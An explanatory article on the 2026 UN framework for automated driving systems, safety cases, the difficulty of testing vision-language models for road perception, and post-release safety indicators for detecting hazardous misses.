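On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved the first worldwide framework for automated driving systems, made up of two closely related rules. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that one binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, while the other is a template for countries including the United States and China.

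Both require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and to avoid collisions with objects that matter for safety. The maker has to support this with a safety case, which an authority or designated assessor reviews. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) states that the evidence has to combine simulation, controlled tests and real-world data. UN News (2026) adds that simulation tools have to meet strict credibility criteria.

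The rules leave much of the perception argument to the maker. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance threshold. Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, makers should explain how they define and apply the comparison with a human driver, but no approach is presumed better than another. Two companies could therefore meet the same rule with quite different miss rates.

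As of December 2026, the binding rule, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The template doesn't bind anyone until a country writes it into its own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited views on how the template might relate to future US rules. Work on amendments is planned, and according to GlobalAutoRegs, final drafts are due by January 2029.

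The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The text on EUR-Lex requires a safety management system, sets criteria for assessing virtual test results, and specifies data manufacturers must report once the vehicles are in use.

Neither UN rule covers driver assistance. Supervised FSD therefore falls outside them, even though its cameras and networks face the same pedestrians.

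### Where vision-language models don't fit

This approach is harder to apply to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words. Its answers may include no box to compare with a labelled one and no confidence score to calibrate, and they can change when someone repeats the same question. If the developer doesn't disclose the training data, engineers can't rule out that the model was trained on the test images.

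In the nuScenes test by Mahawatta Dona and colleagues, the best of three such models, GPT-4.5-preview, correctly listed every road user and traffic light in 28.7% of images, and the open model LLaVA did so in 7.8%. All three missed real objects more often than they listed nonexistent ones (1,591 versus 252 for GPT-4.5-preview). Newer models would probably do better, but the test shows how engineers can at least count errors before release.

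Using a second model as a monitor worked badly. LLaVA described each image five times, and GPT-4o checked whether the first answer agreed with the others. In one run, the check flagged 305 of 310 wrong answers, but also 633 of 690 correct ones. Those totals don't fit LLaVA's 7.8% success rate in the main test, so the exact figures are doubtful. The delay is a clearer problem, because the models took about six seconds per response and a car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres in that time.

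The researchers argue that existing car-safety standards give little concrete guidance on testing such models. They also expect the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act to apply, including those on documentation and human oversight. But for vehicles that need type approval, the Act mostly leaves those requirements to future vehicle legislation.

### Paperwork and how to test it

A company can write a long, orderly safety case that is still wrong. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official inquiry found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe. Self-driving companies have an incentive to make the same assumption, since they usually write the safety case after investing heavily in the car.

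Vague claims make this easier. Salay and colleagues quote one from a framework by the self-driving truck company Aurora: "the systems engineering process is appropriate for safety critical design". It is hard to imagine a test result that would disprove it. Testing could disprove a more specific claim, such as that the detector has a hazardous miss in at most one of 1,000 encounters.

Independent assessment is one reply to the criticism. An outside assessor has less reason than the company to assume the car is safe, and can ask for the failures the company left out. But the assessor depends on the company's data and may know less about the network than the people who built it. Approval can also give false reassurance. The motoring federation FIA warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating the UN rules as "the definitive validation of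 this technology".

The stronger reply is to keep testing the claims after release. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold tied to a particular claim. In the pedestrian example, 1,000 cars each driving 100 miles a day should have about one hazardous miss per day, or 30 per month. If an update doubled the rate, the company would count about 60 in a month. Chance alone typically moves the monthly count by only five or six, so the company would notice the change within weeks. A doubling of serious crashes could go undetected for hundreds of millions of miles.

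To count the pedestrians a car misses, engineers can reanalyse its recordings with a larger network that also uses later frames, in which the pedestrians are closer and easier to detect. If this network finds someone at 10 metres, engineers can trace that person back to 40 metres and check when the car's own detector first responded. The count excludes pedestrians whom both networks miss. Czarnecki and Salay also suggest tracking how often the cars encounter images unlike the training data, which could reveal a change in the streets before it causes misses.

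The UN rules require makers to monitor their systems in service and report significant safety events. This reporting is a weaker check than the indicators, because most hazardous misses end without a crash and may never count as an event. It also depends on whether the company can identify its own crashes, which Tesla could not always do with FSD.
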